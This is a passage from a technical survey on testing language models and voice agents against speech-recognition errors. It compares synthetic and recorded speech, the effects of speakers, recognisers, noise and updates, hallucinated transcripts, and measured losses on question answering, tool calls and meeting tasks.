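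One reason Jung and colleagues give for generating errors from text is that synthetic audio differs from human audio. The comparisons above don't justify this choice, since errors generated from text may be even less like those from human speech. Their own generator, for example, made many more errors than the recogniser it imitated.

### Recorded requests to an assistant

Kubis and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. They used SLURP, a collection of requests to a home assistant spoken by over a hundred people in home and office conditions, at varying positions relative to the microphones. They transcribed both the recordings and synthetic versions of the requests with Whisper, then calculated their six robustness scores for each set. The scores differed by 0.03 on average and never by more than 0.08. The table shows R1, the share of correct answers that remain correct despite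 recognition errors.

| | Human recordings | FastSpeech voice | Tacotron voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| WER | 16.3% | 11.7% | 11.2% |
| R1, domain | 88.8% | 87.7% | 90.6% |
| R1, intent | 85.6% | 82.8% | 86.4% |
| R1, slots | 49.7% | 42.8% | 45.9% |

For domains and intents, the human recordings score between the two synthetic voices. Kubis and colleagues conclude that synthetic speech can replace human recordings for their method.

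This is compatible with NoiseQA, because the two studies count different sentences. The robustness scores leave out error-free transcripts, while the F1 scores in NoiseQA cover all the questions and so also depend on how many of them contain errors. Suppose that recognition alters 40 of every 100 requests spoken by the Tacotron voice and 55 of every 100 spoken by people. These two numbers are made up, but the WERs suggest a difference in this direction. If the model understood all the written requests correctly, the errors would spoil

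40 × (1 − 0.864) ≈ 5 intents with the synthetic voice

55 × (1 − 0.856) ≈ 8 intents with the human speakers

The R1 scores differ by less than one point, but about 50% more requests would fail with recorded human speech than with simulated errors. For an assistant like this one, each synthetic error seems to do about as much harm as a real one, but the simulation produces too few errors.

Other factors probably contribute too. The errors in NoiseQA were worse individually as well as more numerous. Whisper is a stronger recogniser than those available in 2021 and may cope better with unfamiliar voices. The tasks also differ. Choosing one of 60 intents often takes only one or two clear words, while a system usually can't answer a question about a particular person if the name is lost.

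Oddly, slot scores are 4 to 7 points lower on synthetic speech than on recordings of real users. Mistakes by the synthetic voices may partly explain the gap. In the listening test described earlier, the voice had probably misread the request in about 15% of the sampled cases. Many slots are names, which are hard to pronounce from their spelling. The human recordings may also contain many additional transcripts with only a small, harmless error, which would raise their average score without making the recordings any easier overall.

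Kubis and colleagues compared error totals for synthetic and recorded speech, but didn't check whether the same requests failed in both. The totals can agree even if synthetic speech produces some errors that no user would cause and misses some that real users do cause.

### Human voices with simulated noise

A tester can also record people once and simulate only their surroundings. For *ASR-GLUE*, Feng, Cai and colleagues (2021) hired six native speakers from the United States to read the test sentences for six language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They used the original recordings as the quiet version and made two noisier versions by adding room echo and background sounds, such as ringing phones and passing vehicles, at signal-to-noise ratios of 15 and 10 dB.

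Their recogniser, which they built with Kaldi, had a WER of 12–25% on the quiet recordings, depending on the task. This rose to 24–39% at 15 dB and 27–47% at 10 dB. Most of the increase came between the quiet and 15 dB conditions, when echo was also introduced. Testers who add noise but no echo may therefore miss an important cause of errors, although the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

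Feng and colleagues sorted the errors in the film reviews into four types. The most common was replacing a word with a similar-sounding one ("lift" became "lived"). The others were insertions, deletions, and words that run together ("stand for" became "Stanford"). As the noise increased, similar-sounding replacements and deletions became more common, while the other two types stayed about the same. Ohashi and Higashinaka also found that deletions increased when they added noise to synthetic speech, so the synthetic voice is probably not the cause. Noise in a real room could still have different effects, because in both studies a program added the noise afterwards.

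ASR-GLUE is less realistic in its choice of sentences. Feng and colleagues excluded sentences with abbreviations, amounts of money, unusual names or addresses, which are details that a booking or a payment depends on. They also let speakers make small changes, such as saying "can't" for "cannot", and these count as errors against the original text even if the recogniser transcribed them correctly.

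They also report that noise affected people much less than it affected BERT. But the people listened to the recordings, while BERT had only the transcripts, so some of the difference is due to the recogniser rather than to a weakness in BERT's understanding of language.

### Looser uses of "realistic"

Some tests are presented as realistic without any comparison with recorded speech. *NATURE* (Alfonso-Hermelo, Rashid and colleagues, 2021) alters written requests to voice assistants by adding fillers ("like", "if you can"), replacing words with synonyms, or replacing a word with one that sounds similar, which it calls a "speako". To make a speako, a program picks a word at random, converts it into phonetic symbols and looks for the closest match among words that are common in Wikipedia. For example, "Let me watch a comedy video" becomes "let me which a comedy video".

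An altered request is "realistic" here if it keeps its original meaning. To check this, 14 language and machine-learning researchers judged whether the labels of 120 altered requests still fitted. The two groups of participants accepted 89% and 86% of the intent labels, compared with about 98% for unaltered requests. So even by this definition, some altered requests have the wrong expected answer, and a model marked wrong on them may be right.

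With one speako in every request, the share of requests that a BERT-based model understood completely fell from 81% to 59%. Adding a filler at the end instead, such as "if you can", lowered it to 40%, although these words are easy to recognise and don't change the request. These drops are good evidence that the model relied on superficial patterns, but poor evidence of how often a voice assistant would fail, because NATURE changes every request exactly once and so spreads its changes too evenly, as other random edits do. The text noise labelled "ASR errors" in some robot tests is even less realistic and has little to do with speech.

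Other researchers check whether the synthetic voice sounds right. For *S³-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of spoken science questions, four annotators each listened to 100 synthetic samples and judged 98–100% of them phonetically accurate. The paper cites this as confirmation that the benchmark simulates realistic questions. The check rules out mispronounced technical terms, but it can't establish that a recogniser would make the same errors on synthetic speech as on real speech, and a perfectly clear voice will probably cause too few errors.

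In *MultiVox* (2025), listeners rated professional voice actors 4.5 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 3.3 for a commercial text-to-speech system from ElevenLabs and 2.1 for the open-source CosyVoice. The test's questions depended on cues such as emotion, which are hard to synthesize, so MultiVox uses only recordings of actors. But actors also speak clearly, so a natural voice may not cause the usual number of recognition errors.

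### Cloned voices and current recognisers

The tests that compared the effect on a language system date from 2021 to 2023, and synthetic voices and recognisers have improved since. *Synthetic Twins* (Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues, 2026) makes a more detailed comparison with current technology, but tests only the recogniser. The researchers selected 507 recordings of Turkish sentences that volunteers had made on their own devices, and produced several synthetic copies of each. One copy used a stock voice. Another used a clone of the speaker's voice, made from a different recording that appeared to be by the same person. A third added the original recording's "channel" to the clone, meaning its background noise, its balance of high and low frequencies, and the effects of MP3 compression.

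Then they ran 19 recognisers on the copies and the originals. To find out whether the same sentences were difficult, they ranked the sentences by WER in each version and calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They also expressed the quality of each synthetic set as the number of real recordings that it is worth. If W is a recogniser's WER on all the real recordings, W(S) its WER on the synthetic set, and Ŵ(n) its WER on n real recordings drawn at random, the worth is the n for which

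E|Ŵ(n) − W| = |W(S) − W|

A small random sample of real recordings gives a word error rate (WER) that is somewhat off by chance. A synthetic set is equivalent to 50 real recordings if its WER is off by as much as that of a typical random sample of 50.

| Cloning program and copy | Average gap in WER (points) | Agreement on difficult sentences | Worth (recordings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XTTS, stock voice | 5.3 | 0.40 | 10 |
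| XTTS, clone | 2.5 | 0.48 | 60 |
| XTTS, clone and channel | 4.9 | 0.47 | 22 |
| Chatterbox, stock voice | 2.5 | 0.47 | 66 |
| Chatterbox, clone | 3.2 | 0.62 | 23 |
| Chatterbox, clone and channel | 1.9 | 0.58 | 70 |
| VoxCPM2, stock voice | 13.4 | 0.56 | 2 |
| VoxCPM2, clone | 9.3 | 0.65 | 4 |
| VoxCPM2, clone and channel | 6.5 | 0.61 | 8 |
| The same real recordings | 0 | 1 | 309 |

(The real recordings are worth fewer than 507 because Tuncer and colleagues chose them for their match with another recording, so they aren't a random sample.)

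A better synthetic voice can make the places where errors occur more realistic but their number less so. VoxCPM2 produced the clones most similar to the speakers and agreed best with the real recordings on which sentences are difficult. But its speech was so easy to recognise that the WER was far too low, and the whole set was only as useful as a handful of real recordings.

Cloning the speaker helped put errors in the right places, while the recording channel mainly changed the number of errors. Changing the number helped when the synthetic speech was too easy to recognize but did harm when it wasn't, as with the XTTS clone. Ordinary noise had a similar effect. When Tuncer and colleagues added standard background noise or echo to much-too-easy speech from another program, Piper, its worth rose from 4 recordings to between 31 and 39, but agreement on the difficult sentences fell from 0.48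 to about 0.4. The common practice of adding noise until the WER looks right may therefore make a simulation worse at predicting which requests will fail.

Even good synthetic copies are unreliable for individual sentences. With XTTS, the recogniser made an error on the copy but not on the real recording in about a quarter of recogniser-sentence pairs. A tester who finds a request that fails with a synthetic voice should test it with a human speaker before assuming that users will have the same problem.

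As in NoiseQA, synthetic speech reproduced the rankings better than the amounts. The 19 recognisers ranked in a similar order on real and synthetic speech, with a Kendall's τ between 0.78 and 0.95 (1 means an identical order). However, Tuncer and colleagues note that in an earlier comparison, 2M-BELEBELE, synthetic copies did not reliably reproduce the ranking of three recognisers, even for widely spoken languages. Their own results come from people reading Turkish sentences, and spontaneous speech may differ more from its synthetic copies.

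The gap is larger for speakers whom synthetic voices imitate poorly. *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026) reports that a recogniser trained on synthetic speech had a WER of 2.1% on synthetic children's speech and 16.4% on real children's speech. The training explains only some of this difference, because a recogniser trained only on recordings of real children also had a lower WER on synthetic speech (3.8%) than on real speech from one of the study's two collections (14.6%). The paper recommends always pairing synthetic tests with recordings of real children.

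Neither of these 2026 studies passed the transcripts on to a language system. No published study seems to have done so with current models, using cloned and recorded versions of the same requests. The result is hard to predict from the older tests. A current language model can often guess a misheard word, which could shrink the gap between synthetic and human speech. But the gap could also grow if the model repairs mostly the mild errors that synthetic voices cause.

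## Whose speech and which recogniser does a test represent?

Even if synthetic speech caused the same errors as human speech, the faulty transcripts would still come from particular voices, a particular setting and one version of one recogniser. A language model that handles those transcripts well may fail with another speaker or after the next update to the recogniser.

### The recogniser

In the tests by Ravichander and colleagues, BERT's F1 score fell from 84.7 on the written questions to 67.1 when Google's recogniser transcribed the human readers, and to 43.6 when Kaldi did. The drop was more than twice as large with Kaldi. About half of Kaldi's transcripts contained an "unknown" marker. The paper gives BERT's score as 54.4 on transcripts with a marker and 32.3 on those without, but these two figures are probably swapped. A test with Kaldi's transcripts would now largely measure how a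 model handles a marker that will rarely appear in its input.

Recent recognisers still differ a good deal on the same audio. Freisinger, Seeberger and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Waves*, ran six of them on English YouTube videos and had two models divide each transcript into topics. One model used only the text. The other, with less than half as many parameters, also used two seconds of audio on either side of each sentence boundary, where a pause or a change of pitch may signal a new topic. On the original transcripts, the text-only model had an F1 score of 48.8 and the model with audio had 53.0. The table shows how many points each lost with three of the recognisers.

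| Recogniser | WER | Loss, text only | Loss, text and audio | Lead of the model with audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original transcripts) | – | – | – | 4.2 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 19.6% | 4.1 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| Whisper tiny | 24.9% | 5.8 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| Vosk small | 38.1% | 12.8 | 5.8 | 11.1 |

Vosk small is a lightweight Kaldi model that runs in real time on an ordinary processor. A developer who tested with Vosk would conclude that audio is almost twice as valuable as one who tested with Whisper large-v3 would. The number of errors may not explain all of the difference. The text-only model lost about 0.3 points for each additional point of WER between the largest and the smallest Whisper, and about 0.5 between the smallest Whisper and Vosk. Either each additional error does more damage as errors accumulate, or Vosk's errors are individually worse. These losses were measured on dividing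 long videos into topics, which is quite unlike acting on a short request, so their sizes may not apply to assistants.

The name of a recogniser doesn't fully determine its errors either, because some recognisers are general models that transcribe on instruction, and the wording of the instruction can affect their errors. In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the same recordings with ten versions of one instruction. The standard deviation of the error rate across the ten versions was at most 0.6 points on English speech but 46 points on recordings of Chinese children.

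Some developers also have a language model correct the transcript before anything else uses it. Hao, Amooie and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?*, tried this with West Frisian, a language with about 400,000 speakers in the Netherlands. GPT-5.1 corrected each sentence using the recogniser's five best guesses, which lowered WER from 13.5% to 8.9%. It repaired 1,751 errors and introduced 422, about one in six of those that remained. A test that skipped the correction step would not contain the errors GPT-5.1 introduced.

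### The speaker

Ravichander and colleagues also had four people read the same 100 questions aloud. These are the F1 scores of their four question-answering models on the transcripts:

| Reader | BiDAF | BiDAF-ELMo | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian woman | 62.9 | 62.7 | 67.3 | 74.3 |
| Scottish man | 60.1 | 62.5 | 65.6 | 67.5 |
| Indian woman | 58.1 | 56.2 | 59.8 | 60.7 |
| Indian man | 31.6 | 29.3 | 33.0 | 34.1 |

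BERT's scores for the two Indian readers differed by 27 points, while its scores for Google's two synthetic Indian voices, a woman's and a man's, differed by less than one point. Changing a synthetic voice's accent setting thus covers little of the variation among people who share an accent. Ravichander and colleagues did not control the recording conditions, and they warn against drawing conclusions about any group from these scores.

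The comparison between models also depends on the reader. RoBERTa led BERT by 7 points with the Russian reader but by about one with either Indian reader. BiDAF-ELMo beat plain BiDAF on the written questions but was clearly ahead with only one of the readers. Differences of two points on 100 questions may be chance, but a tester with a single reader could not tell.

Larger studies have found consistent differences between groups of speakers. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) tested recognisers from Apple, Amazon, Google and IBM on speakers from the Pacific Northwest of the United States. Average WER was 15% for Caucasian Americans, 20% for African Americans, 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23% for ChicanX speakers. The group with the highest WER differed between companies. Google's recogniser made the most errors on African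 American speech (26%), while IBM's had a WER of 21% on both African American and Caucasian speech and 35% on ChicanX speech. In this comparison, the choice of recogniser mattered at least as much as the choice of speakers, since Amazon's WER for its worst group was 13%, lower than any of the other three achieved for their best.

Accents from outside the United States can widen the gap further. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 recognisers from 2021 to 2025 on eight sets of accented English. Each set compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest average WER. The average gap ranged from 9 points, between southern British and Irish English, to 26 points, between mainstream American and Vietnamese-accented English. Choosing the accent with the highest WER makes the gap large by design, but most recordings are of people reading simple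 prepared sentences, which are easier to transcribe than conversation.

Tay and colleagues tested seven recognisers and found that an advantage with one kind of speaker may not carry over to another language. Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio got 7.5% of characters wrong in regionally accented Mandarin, compared with 38–62% for the other six, but it had the highest WER of the seven on accented English (6.8%). Every recogniser had a WER between 18% and 29% on English-speaking children but made almost no errors on English speakers over 50.

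Speech-native models, which can answer without writing a transcript, can also be less accurate with some accents. In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8% of spoken comprehension questions correctly when the voice had a General American accent and 88.1% when it had a Mandarin accent. A second commercial model's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 89.8%.

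### The setting

"Background noise" covers conditions with very different effects. Tay and colleagues used software to add one problem at a time to recordings of real people. The table gives the average WER of the seven recognisers on English, for sentences read aloud and for conversation.

| Condition | Read sentences | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Original recording | 4.1% | 19.9% |
| Landline telephone | 10.4% | 20.5% |
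| Older mobile telephone | 5.2% | 22.9% |
| Echo | 9.5% | 31.9% |
| Distant microphone | 15.8% | 26.0% |
| Distortion from excessive volume | 15.6% | 30.6% |
| Three to five short gaps filled with noise | 6.7% | 87.6% |

A distant microphone was the most damaging condition for read sentences, while the gaps were the most damaging for conversation, even though each lasted less than half a second and covered none of the words. The gaps were among the mildest problems for read sentences, so a tester who used only read speech would have dismissed them. Their effect on conversation also varied by language, raising the character error rate by 10 points in Chinese and by about 120 in Japanese and Korean.

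Even a single kind of noise affects some requests far more than others. When Tay and colleagues gradually increased the echo in recordings given to Qwen2-Audio, the average WER rose slowly, but the 90th-percentile WER rose faster. The average can therefore look acceptable when a minority of requests are already unusable.

*Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (2026), a Hugging Face post by the voice company Hume about its own benchmark, reports a WER roughly four times as high with background noise as with background music. A single score for "background audio" would hide this difference. Hume sells evaluations of this kind, and the post doesn't state how loud the noise and the music were.

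A clean recording doesn't guarantee few errors. Hao and colleagues trained their Frisian recogniser on Common Voice, a public collection of sentences read aloud by volunteers, and its word error rate was 13.5% on other recordings from that collection. The rate was 21.1% on new recordings made in a sound-insulated laboratory, where four men read from a storybook and from sentences written for the study. The new texts and speakers differed from the training data, which probably outweighed the benefit of better sound.

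Public recordings may make commercial recognisers look more accurate than they are, for a similar reason. In preliminary tests described in the Hugging Face post, several models reproduced known mistakes in the reference texts of public benchmarks. Some also restored words that the testers had masked in the audio, presumably because they had been trained on those sentences. A recogniser may therefore make fewer errors on a well-known speech collection than on users' own requests.

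### The year

Error sets for mainstream American speech have become outdated mainly because newer recognisers make fewer mistakes. For other accents, Metzger and colleagues found that the gap with mainstream American speech had narrowed by a statistically significant amount in only two of their eight sets. In one of those, a collection of British and Irish accents, the gap has widened again with the latest releases.

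Individual changes could be large. Meta's MMS, from 2023, had a word error rate 65 points higher than an earlier version of Whisper on one set of sentences read by speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language. MMS was meant to cover over 1,000 languages, not to replace Whisper, so this isn't an ordinary upgrade. But the developers of these systems had little chance to notice such losses, since only 12 of the 61 evaluations in their technical reports considered a variety of accents.

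Even ordinary updates to a recogniser change its errors. In *Towards NLU Model Robustness to ASR Errors at Scale*, Nechaev, Ruan and Kiss (2021) collected transcripts from two releases of Alexa's recogniser about half a year apart. They added each set separately to the training data of a program that sorts requests by domain, and tested the program on transcripts from the newer release. In three domains, the newer set reduced the error rate by 2.8% in relative terms and the older set by 2.0%. Over all domains, adding the older set gave worse results on the transcripts than adding no data. This evidence is from 2021 and concerns training, but a test set consists of the same kind of transcripts and presumably becomes outdated in the same way.

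#### Text that nobody spoke

The kind of error has changed as well. Older recognisers often failed visibly, with unknown markers or non-words such as "pantols". Many current ones choose each word partly from the words they have already written, as a language model does. If the audio is short, unclear or silent, the previous words can outweigh it, and the recogniser writes a plausible sentence that has nothing to do with the recording. Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, describe this as one possible result of the audio no longer guiding the transcript. When they intervened in the late stages of two recognisers of a different design, the output became garbled or repetitive instead, and none of 354 outputs was fluent invented text.

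How often a recogniser outputs text that nobody spoke depends on the recording. Koenecke and colleagues reported in 2024 that about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained text with no basis in the audio, and that roughly 38% of these were potentially harmful or misleading. A Polish team found in 2025 that Whisper large-v3 output text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech, as when an assistant's microphone opens by accident. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites both figures.

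The same Polish team then examined real speech in *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026). They ran seven recognisers on 119 hours of company earnings calls and selected the clips on which the recognisers disagreed most. Annotators listened to 3,611 clips and marked every word or phrase in the transcripts that didn't correspond to any sound in the recording. Depending on the recogniser, between 21% and 44% of the transcripts contained invented text. These rates are far higher than in normal use because the team chose difficult clips.

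Much of the invented text is repetitive, which makes it useful to testers. On average, ten phrases made up 55% of a recogniser's inventions, and all seven recognisers produced "thank you", "okay" and "yeah". A tester can imitate many of these cases by adding a stock phrase to a request. The rest are harder to imitate and more dangerous. GPT-4o mini judged over a quarter of each recogniser's inventions to be severe distortions of the meaning. Some of these occurred in transcripts with a WER as low as 6.25%, so WER is a poor way to find them.

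Short commands are especially vulnerable to recognition errors. Tay and colleagues tested recordings of fewer than six words, the length of requests such as "stop" or "next". On the English recordings, the seven recognisers had a WER of 39–74% and scored 21–39% on a separate measure of invented or distorted meaning. English recordings that stopped mid-sentence led to fewer such errors, but a recogniser that completes "delete" as "delete all" could do a lot of damage. People who listened to samples from the benchmark made errors on only 4.7% of the words, so the audio was mostly intelligible.

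An error set from a weak recogniser has the wrong mix of errors for testing a current product, even if its WER is right. It includes broken words that a better recogniser would have transcribed correctly, and may lack fluent phrases that nobody said, such as an invented "thank you". A model can fail such a test on problems that its users no longer meet, or pass it and still act on an invented phrase. The results for children and for some accents show that error rates can still be high. But a tester who wants to represent those speakers should record them and transcribe the recordings with the current recogniser, because a weak recogniser transcribing an American voice is likely to make different mistakes.

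### What a test report should state

A reader can judge how far a result applies only if the report describes the speech and the recogniser in enough detail. The example in this table is made up.

| Item | Example of a sufficient description |
|---|---|
| Voices | 24 people, six for each of four accents, reading written requests; scores for each speaker as well as the average |
| Noise | Kitchen noise at an SNR of 10 dB plus echo, added by software; the same recordings without either |
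| Recogniser | Whisper large-v3, language set to English, exact instruction, no correction afterwards; for an online service, the date of the run |
| WER | For each accent and noise level, with the rules for numbers and punctuation; the share of transcripts without errors; how often the recogniser wrote text for silent recordings |

The date matters for online services because a company can update a recogniser without changing its name. Keeping the audio is also useful because testers can transcribe it again after each update, whereas stored transcripts reflect only the version of the recogniser that produced them.

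## How much do language models and voice agents lose to recognition errors?

In published tests, systems lose anywhere from none to more than a third of their correct answers to recognition errors. The word error rate (WER) explains only part of this range, because some tasks depend on exact names and numbers while others barely depend on the wording.

### Exam questions with simulated errors

In 2024, Wang and colleagues in Singapore tested ChatGPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. They added recognition errors to the question sentences using the four generators described earlier, which had been trained on a small recogniser's mistakes. For comparison, they also made versions with typing errors, grammatical mistakes, and optical character recognition (OCR) errors, which occur when software reading scanned pages confuses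 letters that look alike.

Recognition errors lowered the accuracy of all three models, and ChatGPT-3.5 was as vulnerable as the two open models. The table shows Mistral's accuracy at four levels of each kind of error, with the word error rate (WER) in brackets. Without errors, Mistral answered 50.4% of the questions correctly.

| Kind of error | Lowest level | Second | Third | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
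| Speech recognition | 46.6% (17%) | 46.4% (20%) | 46.9% (24%) | 44.3% (32%) |
| OCR | 47.2% (5%) | 46.8% (15%) | 43.9% (25%) | 45.3% (35%) |
| Typing | 48.8% (5%) | 46.7% (15%) | 44.6% (25%) | 42.4% (35%) |
| Grammar | 47.5% (7%) | 48.0% (10%) | 49.1% (15%) | 47.5% (22%) |

Recognition errors lowered Mistral's score by 3.5 to 6.1 points. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the loss is 14–24% of the points Mistral scored above that level.

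Wang and colleagues report that OCR errors hurt models more than recognition errors did at a similar WER, and that typing errors were severe too. In their view, OCR and typing errors break words into unfamiliar pieces, while recognition errors mostly leave whole words. They add that the models had probably seen few OCR errors in training, whereas grammatical mistakes, the least harmful kind, are common in training text.

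Mistral's results only partly support this. At a WER of about 24%, its accuracy was highest with recognition errors (46.9%, against 44.6% with typing errors and 43.9% with OCR errors). At 15–17%, accuracy was about the same with all three, and at the highest error level, OCR errors did less harm than recognition errors. Accuracy with OCR errors rose between the third and the highest level, so a difference of a point or two is probably due to chance.

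#### Cleaning the text first

The researchers also had a language model correct each question before Mistral answered it. Mistral's accuracy then depended on which model did the correcting:

| WER of the question | No correction | Corrected by ChatGPT-3.5 | Corrected by Mistral | Corrected by Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.4% | 50.8% | 46.6% | 45.1% |
| 17.2% | 46.6% | 49.5% | 48.0% | 45.4% |
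| 19.7% | 46.4% | 49.7% | 47.2% | 45.6% |
| 23.7% | 46.9% | 50.1% | 48.8% | 44.7% |
| 31.5% | 44.3% | 46.6% | 46.5% | 42.7% |

ChatGPT-3.5 recovered most of the loss up to a word error rate of 24%, but little more than a third of it at 31.5%, presumably because too much of the question was missing. Llama 2 made the loss worse at every error rate. When it corrected the question about an American firm that moves a plant to Brazil, it returned the sentence about the move but dropped the part that asked about gross domestic product.

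Mistral's corrections improved scores on faulty questions but lowered scores on error-free ones by 3.8 points. At a WER of 23.7%, the gain on faulty questions was 1.9 points, so about two thirds of all questions would have to be faulty before correction helped overall. In the restaurant dialogues mentioned earlier, only 55% of the requests contained errors.

The three models are long out of date, and so are the exact losses. Newer models are less likely to damage correct text, but they still do it. In the West Frisian test, GPT-5.1 introduced about one error for every four it repaired.

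### Spoken requests to use a tool

Unlike a four-option exam question, a request to a tool-using agent doesn't come with answers to choose from, and one wrong parameter is enough to make it fail. In *Spoken Function Calling*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) defined 300 everyday tools, such as ones for deleting a reminder or changing a train booking, and had a group of language-model agents write requests for them. A text-to-speech program that imitated many speakers read the requests aloud, with hesitations and self-corrections added. Whisper large-v3-turbo then transcribed the audio with a word error rate of 13.7%.

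The main test has 1,986 items. The model sees the definitions of the tools and has to output a call with the right tool and the right values. These are the results for Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, on the reference text and on the transcripts:

| Type of request | Right tool | Right values (F1) | Whole call right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | 94.0 → 94.9 | 91.2 → 78.9 | 81.7 → 64.6 |
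| Several actions | 92.4 → 92.2 | 93.9 → 77.9 | 81.2 → 51.3 |
| One action, vague, over several turns | 92.4 → 91.2 | 81.4 → 78.5 | 37.3 → 23.8 |
| Several actions, vague, over several turns | 87.1 → 86.8 | 82.3 → 78.7 | 26.0 → 16.6 |
| All | 93.0 → 92.7 | 84.4 → 76.0 | 64.0 → 49.0 |

Recognition errors had almost no effect on which tool the models chose. A model can tell that somebody wants to delete a reminder even if half the sentence is garbled. The errors instead led models to give the tools wrong values, which Peng and colleagues attribute mainly to misheard names and numbers. They don't count the errors by type, but the table fits their explanation.

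Recognition errors lowered scores more on requests with several actions. The score on transcripts was 79% of the score on the reference text for requests with one action and 63% for requests with several. The second ratio is close to the 62% (0.79²) expected for two actions if errors affect each one independently. An assistant that seems reliable on single commands may therefore fail more often when a user asks for several things at once.

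Some of the loss may come from how values are formatted. The synthetic voices read an e-mail address as "abc at gmail dot com", and a model that copies those words into a parameter gets the value wrong even if the recogniser made no mistake.

The language models lost similar proportions of their scores. Qwen3-32B lost 24% and Qwen3-8B lost 25%. Llama-3.1-8B, which scored only 20.9 points on the reference text, also lost 24%.

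Laskar and colleagues found much smaller losses on the Confetti requests. They transcribed the synthetic speech with OpenAI's GPT-4o-Transcribe and passed the text to three models, which lost between 1.7 and 5.2 points. Their speech was probably easier to recognise, since Whisper large-v3 had a WER of only 3–5% on the clean version. Their scoring also gives partial credit for a text value close to the right one. In addition, the models received the earlier conversation in writing, and it may contain the name that the recogniser got wrong.

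### Korean questions about a passage

Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, tested a wider range of error rates. They synthesised 1,500 Korean questions in one voice and added noise at seven signal-to-noise ratios, from 20 dB down to −10 dB, where the noise has ten times the power of the speech. Whisper large-v3 transcribed each question, and a language model then answered the transcribed question using an error-free written passage.

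They measured recognition by the character error rate, which is calculated like WER but on characters, because it is often unclear where one Korean word ends and the next begins. The table gives the F1 scores of four language models for some of the conditions:

| Question | Characters wrong | Qwen2.5-7B | SOLAR-10.7B | Qwen2.5-32B | EXAONE-3.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written | – | 81.9 | 66.3 | 84.9 | 87.0 |
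| Spoken, no noise | 3.2% | 81.3 | 65.2 | 84.1 | 86.3 |
| 5 dB | 6.9% | 79.5 | 63.6 | 82.4 | 83.9 |
| 0 dB | 11.4% | 76.1 | 62.3 | 79.9 | 80.8 |
| −5 dB | 25.8% | 66.6 | 55.6 | 71.0 | 71.8 |
| −10 dB | 49.8% | 51.8 | 46.9 | 58.0 | 58.6 |

Again the models lost similar proportions of their scores. At 0 dB all four kept 93–94% of their score on the written questions, and at −10 dB they kept 63–71%. The two largest models scored highest at every noise level but did not lose a smaller proportion. Jung and Choi conclude that the loss depends mainly on how much information the recogniser has destroyed and much less on the language model. However, their four models are all from 2023 and 2024, and a newer one might be better at guessing the original question.

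The models still kept about two thirds of their scores when half of the characters in the questions were wrong. Part of the reason must be that the passage was intact, since a model can often guess what somebody would ask about it. Running the models without the question would show how well they score by guessing alone.

#### One wrong character

Many Korean word parts of Chinese origin are a single syllable, written as a single character, so one wrong character can change what a question is about. In one example, "the calendar of the Qing dynasty" became "the calendar of the first dynasty". Jung and Choi collected 1,206 cases in which the transcript differed from the question by exactly one character. Qwen2.5-7B had an F1 of 64.7 on these cases, against 81.9 on all the written questions. The error was in a content word in 88% of the cases and in a grammatical particle in the rest. F1 was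 slightly lower for content-word errors (64.3) than for particle errors (67.7).

The wrong character probably doesn't cause the whole 17-point difference. If the cases were spread evenly over the noise levels, about a tenth of the transcripts at each level would have a single-character error, and losing 17 points on a tenth of the questions would lower the average by 1.7 points. In the condition without noise, where other errors are rare, the average fell by only 0.6. More likely, recognisers tend to make single-character errors in questions with unusual names, and the model scores lower on those questions even when they are transcribed correctly. Its score on the written versions of the same questions would show whether this is true.

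#### Warning the model

Jung and Choi added a note to the prompt saying that the question came from a speech recogniser and might contain errors, and asking the model to infer what was meant. Averaged over the seven noise levels, the note changed the F1 of the two largest models by at most 0.6 points. It lowered the F1 of Qwen2.5-7B by 0.8 points and that of SOLAR by 3.7 points.

This fits their view that the information is gone. A warning can make a model doubt a word, but it doesn't provide the word the speaker used. The instruction to infer the original intent may have led the weaker models to reinterpret questions that were fine.

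Jung and Choi left out all questions containing digits because the voice might read the digits in more than one way. Numbers are among the most harmful words to get wrong, so models may lose more on real questions than they did on these.

### Meetings

A much higher recognition error rate barely reduced performance in a study of meetings. *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (Fukuda, Kano and colleagues, 2026) used ten recorded four-person meetings, with 4,051 utterances in total. After each utterance, a model had to work out whom the speaker was addressing, whether someone else would speak next, and who that would be.

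The researchers compared human transcripts with those of Whisper large-v3, which had a word error rate of 24.1% even though each participant wore a headset microphone. With Whisper's transcripts, Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 52.3% to 51.2% at identifying the person addressed and from 66.4% to 65.6% on changes of speaker. Its F1 for the next speaker stayed at 51.1. On a smaller set of 347 utterances, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly worse on the first task with Whisper's transcripts and slightly better on the other two, but it also received the audio and video.

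Fukuda and colleagues explain that many of the errors were fillers and small hesitations that the human transcribers had written down and Whisper had left out. Each omission counts as a deletion, but "um" has little bearing on who speaks next.

The loss was small for two other reasons. Scores had little room to fall, since always answering "the whole group" would be right for 47.6% of the utterances. The tasks also depend more on the preceding conversation than on the current words. Without that conversation, Qwen3-14B's F1 for predicting the next speaker fell from 51.1 to 36.9. The paper doesn't make clear whether the preceding conversation also came from the recogniser or only the current utterance did. If only the utterance did, most of what the model relied on was free of recognition errors.

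### Which words were lost

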